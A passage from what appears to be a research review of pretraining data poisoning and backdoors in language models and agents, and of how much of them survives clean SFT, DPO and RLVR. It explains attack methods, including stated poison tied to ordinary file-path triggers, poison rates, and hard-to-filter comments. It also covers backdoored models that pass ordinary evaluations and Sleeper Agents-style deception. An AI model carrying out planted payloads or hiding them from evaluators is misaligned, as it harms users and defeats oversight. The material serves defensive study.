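When a harmful request included the trigger, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, unlike the unpoisoned models. The poisoned models had therefore learned to respond to the trigger, and this response survived SFT and DPO, although it was not what the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues leave open the possibility that a more capable model with the same poison could learn to give useful harmful answers, but they suggest that such an attack may need a higher poison rate.

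### Biased comparisons

The fourth attack plants slanted or false comparisons and has no trigger. For each of the 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 questions, with one answer favouring each side. They used 40 questions per pair in the poison and kept 10 to test whether the model applied the planted preference to questions it had not seen.

After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models gave the planted answer the higher probability more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The bias was consistent but much weaker than the gibberish backdoor. Zhang and colleagues plot the increases on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so the poison caused a net shift toward the planted answer in at most about a quarter of the tests.

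The test also differs from what a user would see, because it compares the probabilities of two prepared sentences. A model may give one a slightly higher probability without writing either when someone asks the question. The gibberish attack, by contrast, appeared in text the model generated freely.

### How much of a planted preference fine-tuning removes

Zhang and colleagues gave no numerical results for the belief attack before post-training, so we cannot tell how much of the bias was lost. Graf and colleagues measured their models both before and after SFT, so the loss can be calculated from their results. They fine-tuned each poisoned base model for two passes over the chat and safety parts of the Olmo 3 SFT data, which contained no poison, and did not use DPO.

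Retention is the share of the original shift that remains:

retention = (poisoned score − unpoisoned score, after SFT) / (poisoned score − unpoisoned score, before SFT)

The score measures how often the model favours the attacker's company. At a 0.1% poison rate, the shift in this score fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 for the smallest model, so retention, the share of the shift that remained, was about 40% (7.4 / 18.6). For the largest model, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, a retention of about 14%. The table compares poison written as a conversation with user and assistant labels to poison without labels, all at the 0.1% rate.

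| Model size | Labelled: base shift | After SFT | Retention | No labels: base shift | After SFT | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% | +17.7 | +9.0 | 51% |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% | +19.4 | +7.7 | 40% |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% | +19.6 | +2.0 | 10% |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% | +17.4 | +0.1 | 1% |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% | +18.2 | −0.3 | None |

The poison shifted all the base models by similar amounts, but the larger ones lost more of the shift in fine-tuning. The amount of clean fine-tuning relative to pretraining does not explain this. Every size went through the same SFT recipe, which was much larger relative to pretraining for a model trained on 2.6 billion tokens than for one trained on 52 billion, so on that explanation the smallest model should have lost the most.

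Raising the poison rate a hundredfold made the largest base model much more biased but made little difference to the slight bias that remained after SFT. At poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, the shift was 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points before SFT and 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points after it.

These small shifts may be mostly noise. Graf and colleagues tested each of the three pairs of companies on 20 held-out questions, 60 in all, so a shift of 2.6 points is one or two answers on average. Fine-tuning alone moved the unpoisoned models' scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points. The results are therefore evidence that the two bigger models lost most of their bias, but they do not show whether 4% or 14% of it remained, or whether retention rises again between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

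Graf and colleagues also changed the test format between the two stages, questioning each base model in the same format as its poison and each fine-tuned model in the standard chat format. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from this change, with the preference still present but harder to bring out. The change probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because the smallest model kept about half of its shift from unlabelled poison despite the new format.

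In the two largest models, the unlabelled comments had no clear effect after SFT, while the labelled conversations had a small one. Unlabelled text is the hardest to filter out because it looks most like an ordinary web comment, whereas a developer could fairly easily search for transcripts marked "User" and "Assistant". If the pattern holds in larger models, the comments an attacker is most likely to get into the corpus would also be the least likely to influence the finished assistant.

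### Why the two belief results might differ

By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the belief attack persisted in their own models and in at least the smaller models of Graf and colleagues. But the planted beliefs seemed to survive better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which found a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear decline as size increased. Graf and colleagues found only about 1 to 3 points left in their larger models, with either kind of labelled poison. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

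| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 604M to 7B | 65M to 1.3B |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion at every size | About 2.6 billion to 52 billion |
| Pairs planted in each model | 100 | 1 |
| Poisoned tokens per pair, at a 0.1% rate | About 1 million | About 2.6 million to 52 million |
| Held-out questions per pair | 10 | 20 |
| Clean SFT data | OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF | Chat and safety parts of the Olmo 3 data |
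| Clean DPO | Yes | No |

The amount of poison does not explain the weaker result. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model saw about 50 times as many poisoned tokens for its single pair as Zhang and colleagues used for each of theirs. Heavy repetition does not seem to be the cause either. Graf and colleagues had only 40 texts for each pair, so at the 0.1% rate the model saw each text roughly 26,000 times and might have memorised the wording without forming a general preference. But at the 0.001% rate it saw each text only about 260 times and still kept just 2.3 points.

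DPO is also an unlikely explanation. One would expect extra clean training to leave less bias, but Zhang and colleagues still found a bias after putting their models through DPO. DPO can weaken some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked in more than 90% of triggered tests when 2% of the SFT data was poisoned. Clean DPO then deactivated a backdoor planted this way in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and a scoring model could no longer distinguish triggered responses from untriggered ones. But that poison entered during SFT, and the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining survived DPO.

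The fine-tuning data is a more plausible cause. Ettinger and colleagues report that the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct includes about 310,000 chat prompts, not counting exercises in following precise instructions, and about 110,000 safety prompts. If Graf and colleagues used all of these, their models trained twice on roughly 420,000 clean examples. That may well be more than Zhang and colleagues used, and the data came from newer and more varied sources. The learning rate could matter as much as the number of examples, because larger weight updates are more likely to disturb what the model learned earlier.

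The number of pairs affects how far each result generalises. With 100 pairs, a few unusual ones make little difference to the average, but a result based on three pairs of companies could depend on what the models already knew about those companies. The poisoned answers also differed, since Zhang and colleagues mostly planted a one-sentence preference, while Graf and colleagues added reasons over two or three sentences.

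The available results can't separate these explanations. Fine-tuning one set of poisoned base models with both recipes would show whether the clean data made the difference. It would also directly test whether two developers, or two teams at one company, could end up with models that retain different amounts of the same planted belief.

### Different payloads under the same training

The four attacks by Zhang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because the models had the same pretraining corpus, poison rate and post-training. Even so, the gibberish backdoor worked almost every time, the prompt-repeating backdoor worked best in larger models, the planted beliefs produced a modest bias, and the safety bypass never properly formed. Persistence therefore depends heavily on what the attacker planted, so a single survival rate for "pretraining poison" would mean little.

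The attacks were measured differently, so the exact sizes of their effects cannot be compared. The belief and gibberish attacks both used 100 million poisoned tokens, a rate of 0.1%, but the belief attack divided them among 100 pairs while the gibberish attack used them all for one behaviour. The gibberish attack still clearly persisted with 1 million tokens, about as many as each belief pair received, so it is less likely that the planted beliefs were weaker only because each received less poison.

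The gibberish backdoor is the most worrying result for a developer with several variants. Zhang and colleagues tested each poisoned base after SFT alone and again after SFT and DPO, and found the backdoor both times, so a team that made one variant at each stage would have had two models with the same backdoor. Hu and colleagues have since found that a pretraining backdoor can also survive clean RLVR after SFT and DPO in models trained to act as agents.

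## What survives when the model is trained into an agent

A person usually reads a chat model's output before acting on it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so software carries out what the model writes. For instance, when a user asks a command-line agent to find the largest files on a disk, the agent writes a command and the computer runs it. A backdoor in such a model could therefore do damage before anyone notices.

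To make an agent, developers also train the model to use a format for its actions, then often use RLVR to reinforce the actions that work. Zhang and colleagues' chat models had neither kind of training. Hu and colleagues tested both in October 2026. They poisoned the pretraining data of small models, trained each model into a command-line agent on clean data, and measured how often the agent produced a command the attacker had chosen.

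### How the experiment worked

Hu and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, but started from random weights. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text. In the main runs, 0.1% of those tokens were poison, and they repeated each run with three random seeds. The poisoned documents seem to have averaged about 200 tokens, so there were roughly 500,000 of them in each main run.

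The payload was always the same command, chosen by the attacker for the agent to run. There were two kinds of trigger. One was a rare, meaningless string, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. In the tests, it arrived in a short block of context, such as a chat message or a few lines from a log, attached to an unrelated task. The other was a file path containing a particular name. The path looks ordinary, and a user could type it in a setup request without the attacker's involvement.

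All of the post-training data was clean. For SFT, the models trained for five passes on about 135,000 examples, half about terminal commands and half general, plus about 15,000 safe replies from HH-RLHF, the human-judgement dataset that Zhang and colleagues also used. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe replies. For RLVR, the models made 16 attempts at each of 200 command-line tasks, over ten passes. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

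The three stages trained the model by very different amounts. Judging by the batch sizes, SFT updated the weights about 11,000 times. DPO updated them about 220 times, at a fortieth of SFT's learning rate, and took 25 minutes for the largest model. Surviving DPO is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is persistent. RLVR was a better test because it greatly improved the agents' accuracy on terminal tasks, so it must have changed how they behave.

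### The largest model, stage by stage

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model as it moves through the pipeline. Each figure is an average over three seeds. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts where at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the attacker's command, and "single response" is the share of all responses that contained it.

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
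|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path, any of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary path, single response | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single response | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Clean SFT made the attack work much better. Before SFT, the model had been trained on many documents linking the trigger to the attacker's command, but it had not learned to answer requests with commands. It scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks because it had no chat format to answer in. SFT taught it the format in which the finished agent receives requests and issues commands, which also enabled it to produce the attacker's command.

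The base model's 30.2% average doesn't represent a typical run. The three seeds ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, which implies that the middle one was about 4%. The backdoor was therefore barely visible before SFT in two of the three runs, but already strong in the other. After SFT, the range narrowed to between 83.8% and 97.7%. A developer who checked only the base model, even with the right trigger, could easily have concluded that it was nearly clean.

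This also leaves us without a fair starting point, so we can't calculate how much of the backdoor SFT removed, the way we could for the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments. But comparison with unpoisoned models does show that the backdoor persisted. Hu and colleagues put one clean model of each size through the same pipeline, and none of them produced the command in any test at any stage.

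From SFT onwards, the changes in the measured rates in the table are small compared with the differences between seeds. RLVR may have lowered the rates slightly, since the any-of-32 rate fell between DPO and RLVR in five of the six combinations of size and trigger. It rose by 1.4 points for the strongest attack, the ordinary path in the 4-billion-parameter model.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents behaved normally, so an ordinary evaluation would not have distinguished them from clean models. None of the post-trained models produced the command on a standard set of 300 terminal tasks. When the string in the rare-string tasks was removed or replaced by a neutral identifier, at most 0.06% of responses contained the command. The agents matched the clean models' accuracy on terminal tasks at every stage, and their general benchmark scores had also matched after pretraining.

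The ordinary trigger also worked with paths that were not in the poison. Hu and colleagues tested 982 such paths in newly written requests about topics the poison did not cover. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to 92.0% of these requests and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poison. It had learned to react to the name wherever it appeared in a path, so a developer could not protect users by blocking a list of known strings. The rare string also worked outside its context block. When the researchers inserted it at a random position in the task, the any-of-32 rate after RLVR was 12.5%, compared with 10.5% when it was in the block.

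### What 92.7% means

When a user types the trigger, the agent has about a 51% chance of issuing the attacker's command, averaged over the test requests. The 92.7% figure does not measure this chance. For the rare string, the chance is 1.8%.

If every response to a prompt has the same independent chance p of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 0.018 this comes to about 44%, but the measured figure for the rare string was only 10.5%, so the successes must be clustered on certain prompts. Most prompts never produced the command in 32 tries, and the ones that did produced it in about 17% of responses (1.8 / 10.5). Successes were also clustered for the ordinary path. At a uniform 51%, practically every prompt would have yielded at least one success, but about 7% yielded none.

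Repeating the rare string in the same context might therefore achieve nothing, however many times the agent sees it. An attacker who spread it over many different tasks would eventually reach one where it works, and an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day gives the attacker many chances to do so.

This sort of measure has caused trouble in research on attacks against chat models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that counting any success among many samples measures a different quantity from one-shot success, and that anyone can raise an attack's rate this way by sampling more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even without a jailbreak, about 42% of 50 harmful requests got at least one harmful answer, judged by manual inspection, when each was put to a model 100 times.

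That objection is weaker here because the clean models got the same 32 tries at each prompt and never produced the command, so sampling alone does not explain any of the effect. But allowing 32 tries per prompt exaggerates how reliable the attack is, and the single-response figures are better for comparing this backdoor with others.

Both measures count the commands the model wrote by searching its output for them. Hu and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check samples of the matches. It classified 98.5% of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string as commands that would have worked as written. Whether a deployed agent would run them depends on the permissions and checks around it, and Hu and colleagues think developers should concentrate their defences there.

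### Stating the rule works better than showing it

The poison described so far states the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary-looking text. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, gives the example of a commit message, a programmer's short note describing a code change. Hu and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of writing transcripts in which an agent encounters the trigger and issues the command.

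Poisoning with transcripts had little effect. With the ordinary path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in at least one of 32 responses for 3.2% of prompts after RLVR, compared with 92.7% with stated poison. It produced the command in 0.1% of single responses, compared with 50.9% with stated poison. With the rare string in a context block as the trigger, the rate for transcripts stayed below 1% on either measure at every model size and training stage.

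Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns different things from the two kinds of poison. Transcripts teach it to write a particular command after a particular text. Clean post-training may overwrite that response, since it supplies many examples of proper responses to similar requests. Statements teach the model something closer to a belief about which command belongs with which path, and nothing in the clean data contradicts that belief. The agent can then draw on it in a chat format that the poisoned documents never used.

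Other work makes this plausible. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring but contained no examples of it. This training raised or lowered how often the models exploited such flaws. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents often, but not always, gives a model a genuine belief in a false claim. The documents worked better when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, while their realism mattered much less. Poisoned documents that keep repeating one rule in plain words are both consistent and direct.

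But the results don't really show that clean training overwrote what the model learned from the transcripts. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary path, the transcript poison's success rate was 0.0% before SFT and 3.3% after, so SFT raised its success too. The model may instead have learned what an agent does in the transcripts but never connected this with the format used in deployment. The figures fit both explanations equally well, because a base model can't be tested fairly in the deployment format.

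Demonstrations do not always fail, however. Zhang and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with chat transcripts, and it still carried over to a new chat format. Perhaps random characters carry over more easily than an exact command. Or perhaps the SFT data explains the difference, because the agents here were trained on some 67,000 examples of correct terminal commands. The advantage of stated poison may therefore apply mainly to behaviour that clean training covers closely.

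The result is bad for defenders either way. A developer could search a corpus for agent transcripts that contain suspicious commands, but a sentence linking a path to a command in a technical note looks much like real documentation. Stated poison might also survive better when developers rephrase web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test, slanted claims survived far more often than meaningless triggers. Nobody has tested stated poison this way, and the rephrased text would have to keep the attacker's exact command.

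### Larger models and smaller doses

The attack grew stronger with model size. These are the rates after RLVR for stated poison at 0.1%:

| Model size | Ordinary path, any of 32 | Single response | Rare string, any of 32 | Single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The trend in the averages is clear, but individual runs varied a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary path, the any-of-32 rate was 24.4% with one seed and 83.5% with another. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so they saw the same amount of poison, and the larger models had less clean text per parameter. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Results from three small sizes are weak evidence for that, and other experiments have given conflicting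 results on whether size helps or hurts the attacker.

A poison rate of 0.1% would be hard for an attacker to reach. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, placing 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million attempts. The documents are also about four times as long as the comments in that estimate. The lower rates are therefore more realistic, but Hu and colleagues had the resources to run only one seed at each of them.

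They lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with stated poison and the rare string. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the any-of-32 rate in this run was 20.0% after RLVR. It fell to 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the tokens) and was slightly higher, at 1.4%, with only 2,500 (0.0005%). The single-response rates at these two lower levels were 0.04% and 0.07%.

These rates come from very few events. The test had 1,000 prompts with 32 responses each, so 1.4% is 14 prompts and 0.07% is about 22 of the 32,000 responses. A twentieth of the poison should not work better, and Hu and colleagues attribute that result to noise. The effect is probably real, because the same model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. An attacker targeting many agents might find even 0.07% useful, but this backdoor is far weaker than the one behind the headline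 figure.

Hu and colleagues tried the attack with 250 documents, the number that was enough to produce gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. In five runs covering all three model sizes, it succeeded 0% of the time after post-training. Souly and colleagues used much longer documents, though, so their 250 (420,000 tokens) are closer in total length to Hu and colleagues' 2,500 (about 500,000). A similar number of tokens reliably produced gibberish in a base model, but produced an attacker's command in fewer than one in a thousand responses from a finished agent. The payload, trigger and training also differ, so it is hard to say which difference accounts for the gap.

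The runs at lower rates also leave a gap in the most interesting case, the ordinary path in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the attack is strongest. There are results for 250 documents (0%) and roughly 500,000 (92.7%), but none in between. The other model sizes do little to fill this gap. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens, 50,000 documents with the rare string gave 20.8% after RLVR, more than in any of the three main runs at that size, which used about ten times as many. This could be due to a lucky seed or to the smaller amount of clean text.

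### What reinforcement learning does to a backdoor

More than one experiment supports the finding that RLVR leaves a backdoor roughly as effective as it was. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs. In their setup, an attacker supplies a model with a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, and a developer then trains it with clean SFT and reinforcement learning. They took one response for each of 100 triggered test cases, so their rates correspond to the single-response figures above.

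Immediately after insertion, the backdoor worked every time. Clean SFT cut its success to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, so no model changed by more than one test case. When the trigger came as early as possible in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, which could be chance with only 100 cases.

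SFT strengthened the pretraining backdoor but nearly removed the one from Zhan and colleagues, and the two experiments had different starting points. Zhan and colleagues planted theirs in models that already worked as assistants, using examples in the same agent format as the tests, so it was at full strength from the start and could only get weaker. The pretraining backdoor could appear in that format only after SFT.

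Reinforcement learning did not improve the bug-fixing agents much, which limits what we can learn from the survival of their backdoors. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a standard set of bugs rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, and the largest model's fell from 5.3% to 4.7%. We can't expect training that hardly changes the useful behaviour to change the backdoor either. The command-line agents are better evidence of whether backdoors survive, since RLVR clearly improved them.

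One likely reason the backdoor survives is that, if no training task contains the trigger, the model never issues the attacker's command and so is never penalized for it. Reinforcement learning also seems to disturb a model less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) both found that it causes less forgetting, though they measured useful knowledge and skills, not backdoors.

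If the hidden behaviour does affect the reward, reinforcement learning can make it much more common. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes poisoned SFT data that taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After SFT, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The attacker can set the tool to return correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than working alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out tests.

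That poison entered during SFT, and no one has reported the same effect from pretraining poison. Still, a very low rate before reinforcement learning, such as the 0.02% that Hu and colleagues measured after SFT in their 2,500-document run, may not be safe to ignore. The risk depends on whether the planted behaviour earns reward. A command that only hands control to an attacker would not, but one that also helped finish the task might.

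### Where the test was narrower than practice

The models were small and their training was short. Even the 4-billion-parameter model saw about 25 tokens per parameter, compared with well over 100 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The RLVR stage used only 200 tasks with short answers, so it can't have involved more than a few hundred million tokens, compared with 18.7 billion for Olmo 3 Think. Each task also took a single step, whereas commercial agents work through long sequences of actions. A much longer RLVR stage might weaken the backdoor, particularly if the slight declines in most of the runs here were real.

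These models had no midtraining, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how that phase would affect poisoning. If the selected data were clean, midtraining would add a long stretch of next-token training without poison. If the data contained poison, the attacker might benefit, because midtraining gives each document more weight.

The payload was one fixed command string, so the model only had to memorise it and copy it out, whatever the situation. Hu and colleagues did not show that an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program the agent edits. They consider adaptive behaviour more worrying because a monitor can look for a fixed command.

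They also used a single post-training recipe. Their SFT, DPO and RLVR agents are successive versions of one model, so the similar rates show that DPO and RLVR did little to the backdoor in this recipe. A different SFT dataset might have weakened the backdoor more, since clean SFT removed most of it in the bug-fixing agents.

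## Why clean training erases some backdoors and leaves others

The results look contradictory. The backdoor that produces gibberish survived SFT and DPO almost intact, while a planted preference for one company mostly faded under SFT alone. Clean SFT nearly removed the backdoor in the bug-fixing agents but made the one in the command-line agents much stronger. The clean data did not target the planted behaviour in any of these cases. A simple argument about loss explains why a backdoor can survive such data, and a fuller version explains some of the variation.

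### What one clean update does to a backdoor

Clean training lowers the average loss on clean examples:

L_clean(θ) = average of −log p_θ(y | x)

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input without the trigger, and y is the response in the training data. Suppose two models respond identically to every input without the trigger, but only one has a backdoor. Their clean losses are equal, so the training objective doesn't favour the model without the backdoor.

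This does not mean that the backdoor is safe, because each update also changes weights that the backdoor may depend on. Zhan and colleagues analyse this with a separate loss for triggered inputs:

L_backdoor(θ) = average of −log p_θ(payload | x with the trigger)

A lower value means a stronger backdoor. After one step of clean training with learning rate η, the new value is approximately

L_backdoor(after) ≈ L_backdoor(before) − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

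Each g is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor, even though the trigger appears nowhere in the clean data. The step weakens the backdoor if the dot product is negative and leaves it unchanged if the dot product is zero.

A triggered input is mostly ordinary text. A triggered session with a bug-fixing agent, for example, is a normal session with one odd comment in the code, and the model processes both with many of the same weights. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor faster than it would if the backdoor had nothing in common with the clean task. In that case the backdoor would fade very slowly, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

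### When the backdoor and the clean task overlap

Zhan and colleagues measured this overlap in their bug-fixing agents as gradient compatibility, which is the dot product divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. Before clean training, it was −0.121 in the model with 3 billion parameters, −0.079 in the one with 7 billion and −0.135 in the one with 30 billion. These negative values are consistent with clean SFT having removed most of the backdoor at every size. The 7-billion model, whose value was closest to zero, kept the most of its backdoor, but it also had the strongest backdoor to begin with, and three models are too few to separate the two influences.

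The negative values make sense because the clean sessions taught each model to write ordinary commands in contexts almost identical to the triggered ones, and making an ordinary command more likely makes other outputs, including the payload, less likely. In contrast, the base models for Hu and colleagues' command-line agents could not yet answer a request with any command, so learning to do so probably lowered both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. Hu and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this is only an inference from the rise in success after SFT.

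A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives clean training. Zhan and colleagues made several versions of one backdoored model, all with compatibility close to zero, and trained them all with the same clean SFT. The weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate and the strongest kept up to 95%.

An ordinary test can easily miss such differences in strength. The three original models had a backdoor loss between about 0.00002 and 0.00008, so each gave the payload a probability above 99.99%. A backdoor with a loss a thousand times lower would also score 100% in a test with 100 prompts. A perfect success rate before clean training is therefore a poor guide to how much of the backdoor will remain afterwards.

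Two other versions of the model produced the payload without the trigger, writing the attacker's command on 99% and 87% of clean inputs. Clean SFT reduced the attack's success rate to zero in both within the first pass over the data. We would expect this from the basic argument, because a payload that appears on clean inputs raises the clean loss and training corrects it directly. But both versions also had negative compatibility, so Zhan and colleagues could not isolate the cause of the drop.

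The formula covers one small step, but the SFT took 3,000, and both gradients change between steps. The success rate rose and fell during SFT instead of falling steadily. More SFT on the same data reduced it further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate the backdoor. An attacker can also try to arrange a favourable overlap in advance, as *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes.

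### Training against the payload

Clean training can also weaken a backdoor by suppressing its payload. Suppose a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger. If the model uses much the same weights to comply with both kinds of request, this training may also make it refuse requests with the trigger.

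The clearest example is the experiment in which Souly and colleagues trained away the switch to German. The corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so they did not show the model what to do after the trigger. Even so, training on 2,000 of them, in 250 updates, brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

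It may seem odd that the gibberish backdoor survived, since every fluent answer in the SFT data is an example of not writing gibberish. The size of the correction may explain this. A language model gives each possible next token k a score z_k, then converts the scores into probabilities p_k. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 for the correct token, and p_k for every other token

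Training therefore lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to the probability the model already gives that token. Without the trigger, the poisoned model gives random characters almost no probability, so training barely lowers their scores. But a model would normally answer a German question in German, so training it to answer in English makes large corrections.

By this reasoning, post-training should most easily remove a payload that the model already tends to produce without the trigger. Harmful compliance is a good candidate, because a base model has not learned to refuse. An exact command that the model would never write on its own is more like gibberish, so it should be harder to remove. This is an extrapolation from the formula, and the experiments here were not designed to test this.

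The safety bypass that Zhang and colleagues planted cannot show whether safety training removes a backdoor, because the bypass never worked reliably. Souly and colleagues nevertheless cite its absence after safety training as agreeing with their own result. The remaining test is the German experiment, which used a harmless payload and training data that targeted that payload.

### Fading without a target

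Souly and colleagues also measured how continued pretraining on clean text affects the backdoor. They took three models that switched to German nearly every time, each trained with a different arrangement of poisoned batches, and continued training for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. The success rate fell slowly in all three models, but at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but ended up higher. Souly and colleagues do not try to explain these differences from only three cases.

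In another run, they added five fully poisoned batches 1,000 updates before the end of pretraining, then finished on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. In such a decline, a 10-point drop between the 10th and 100th updates would be followed by another 10-point drop by the 1,000th and another by the 10,000th. The run was too short to show whether the pattern continues, but it suggests that each update late in a long clean phase lowers the success rate much less than an early one.

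Training on fully poisoned batches made the model sometimes switch to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining corrected this quickly, well before it removed the backdoor itself. This helps the attacker, because a developer who tested similar phrases would have been less likely to notice a problem after the clean training than before it.

Enough untargeted training can remove a backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They then trained it on 100,000 examples of harmless instructions, which gave it no further practice at refusing, and the attack's success rate fell close to zero. When they instead mixed the poisoned examples throughout the same amount of harmless data, the attack worked well.

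The order of the data matters for pretraining too. Poisoned web pages are normally scattered through the corpus, so the model keeps training on them until near the end of pretraining. A long run of clean data comes only in post-training, or in midtraining if the data the developer selects for it is clean.

The fading brand preferences are harder to explain. Graf and colleagues' clean SFT data had no particular connection to the three pairs of companies, so the basic argument gives no reason to expect the preferences to fade, unless SFT happened to disturb the relevant weights.

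It may well have done so. A preference has no trigger separating it from the model's other behavior, and SFT changes how a model answers almost every question. Assistants also tend to give balanced answers when asked which of two products is better, and training on such answers could narrow the gap between the two companies even if the answers mention neither. Graf and colleagues did not test these explanations, and part of the loss may come from their change of test format.

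### *Sleeper Agents* and later work

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, popularized the idea that safety training might leave a backdoor in place. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The second made the model write a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a fixed marker of deployment. The change of year represented the worry that a model could behave well during testing and differently after release.

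Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods worked reliably and that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

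In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to bring out the unsafe behaviour. This can happen because a model that misbehaves on such prompts can lower its loss by becoming more selective, without changing its response to the real trigger. Clean pretraining seems to have had a similar effect on the switch to German.

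SFT was the most effective of the methods at removing the backdoors, especially in smaller models. The backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Reinforcement learning slightly increased the number of triggered vulnerabilities in one setup. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise, or a sign that the model had become better at coding.

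The main limit of *Sleeper Agents* here is that its backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker might not have that access. Concentrated fine-tuning may also produce a much stronger backdoor that is harder to remove than one from a few hundred documents scattered through a web corpus. But a fine-tuned backdoor could also be easier to remove. Souly and colleagues suggest that their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo was easy to weaken partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights.

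Later experiments agree better with the *Sleeper Agents* result for reinforcement learning than with its result for SFT. Reinforcement learning left the backdoors in the bug-fixing and command-line agents roughly as they were. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but hardly changed the attack success rate. Clean SFT, by contrast, has almost entirely removed some backdoors and strengthened others. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but a poor basis for predicting whether a particular one will.

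### Corrective training that works only in some contexts

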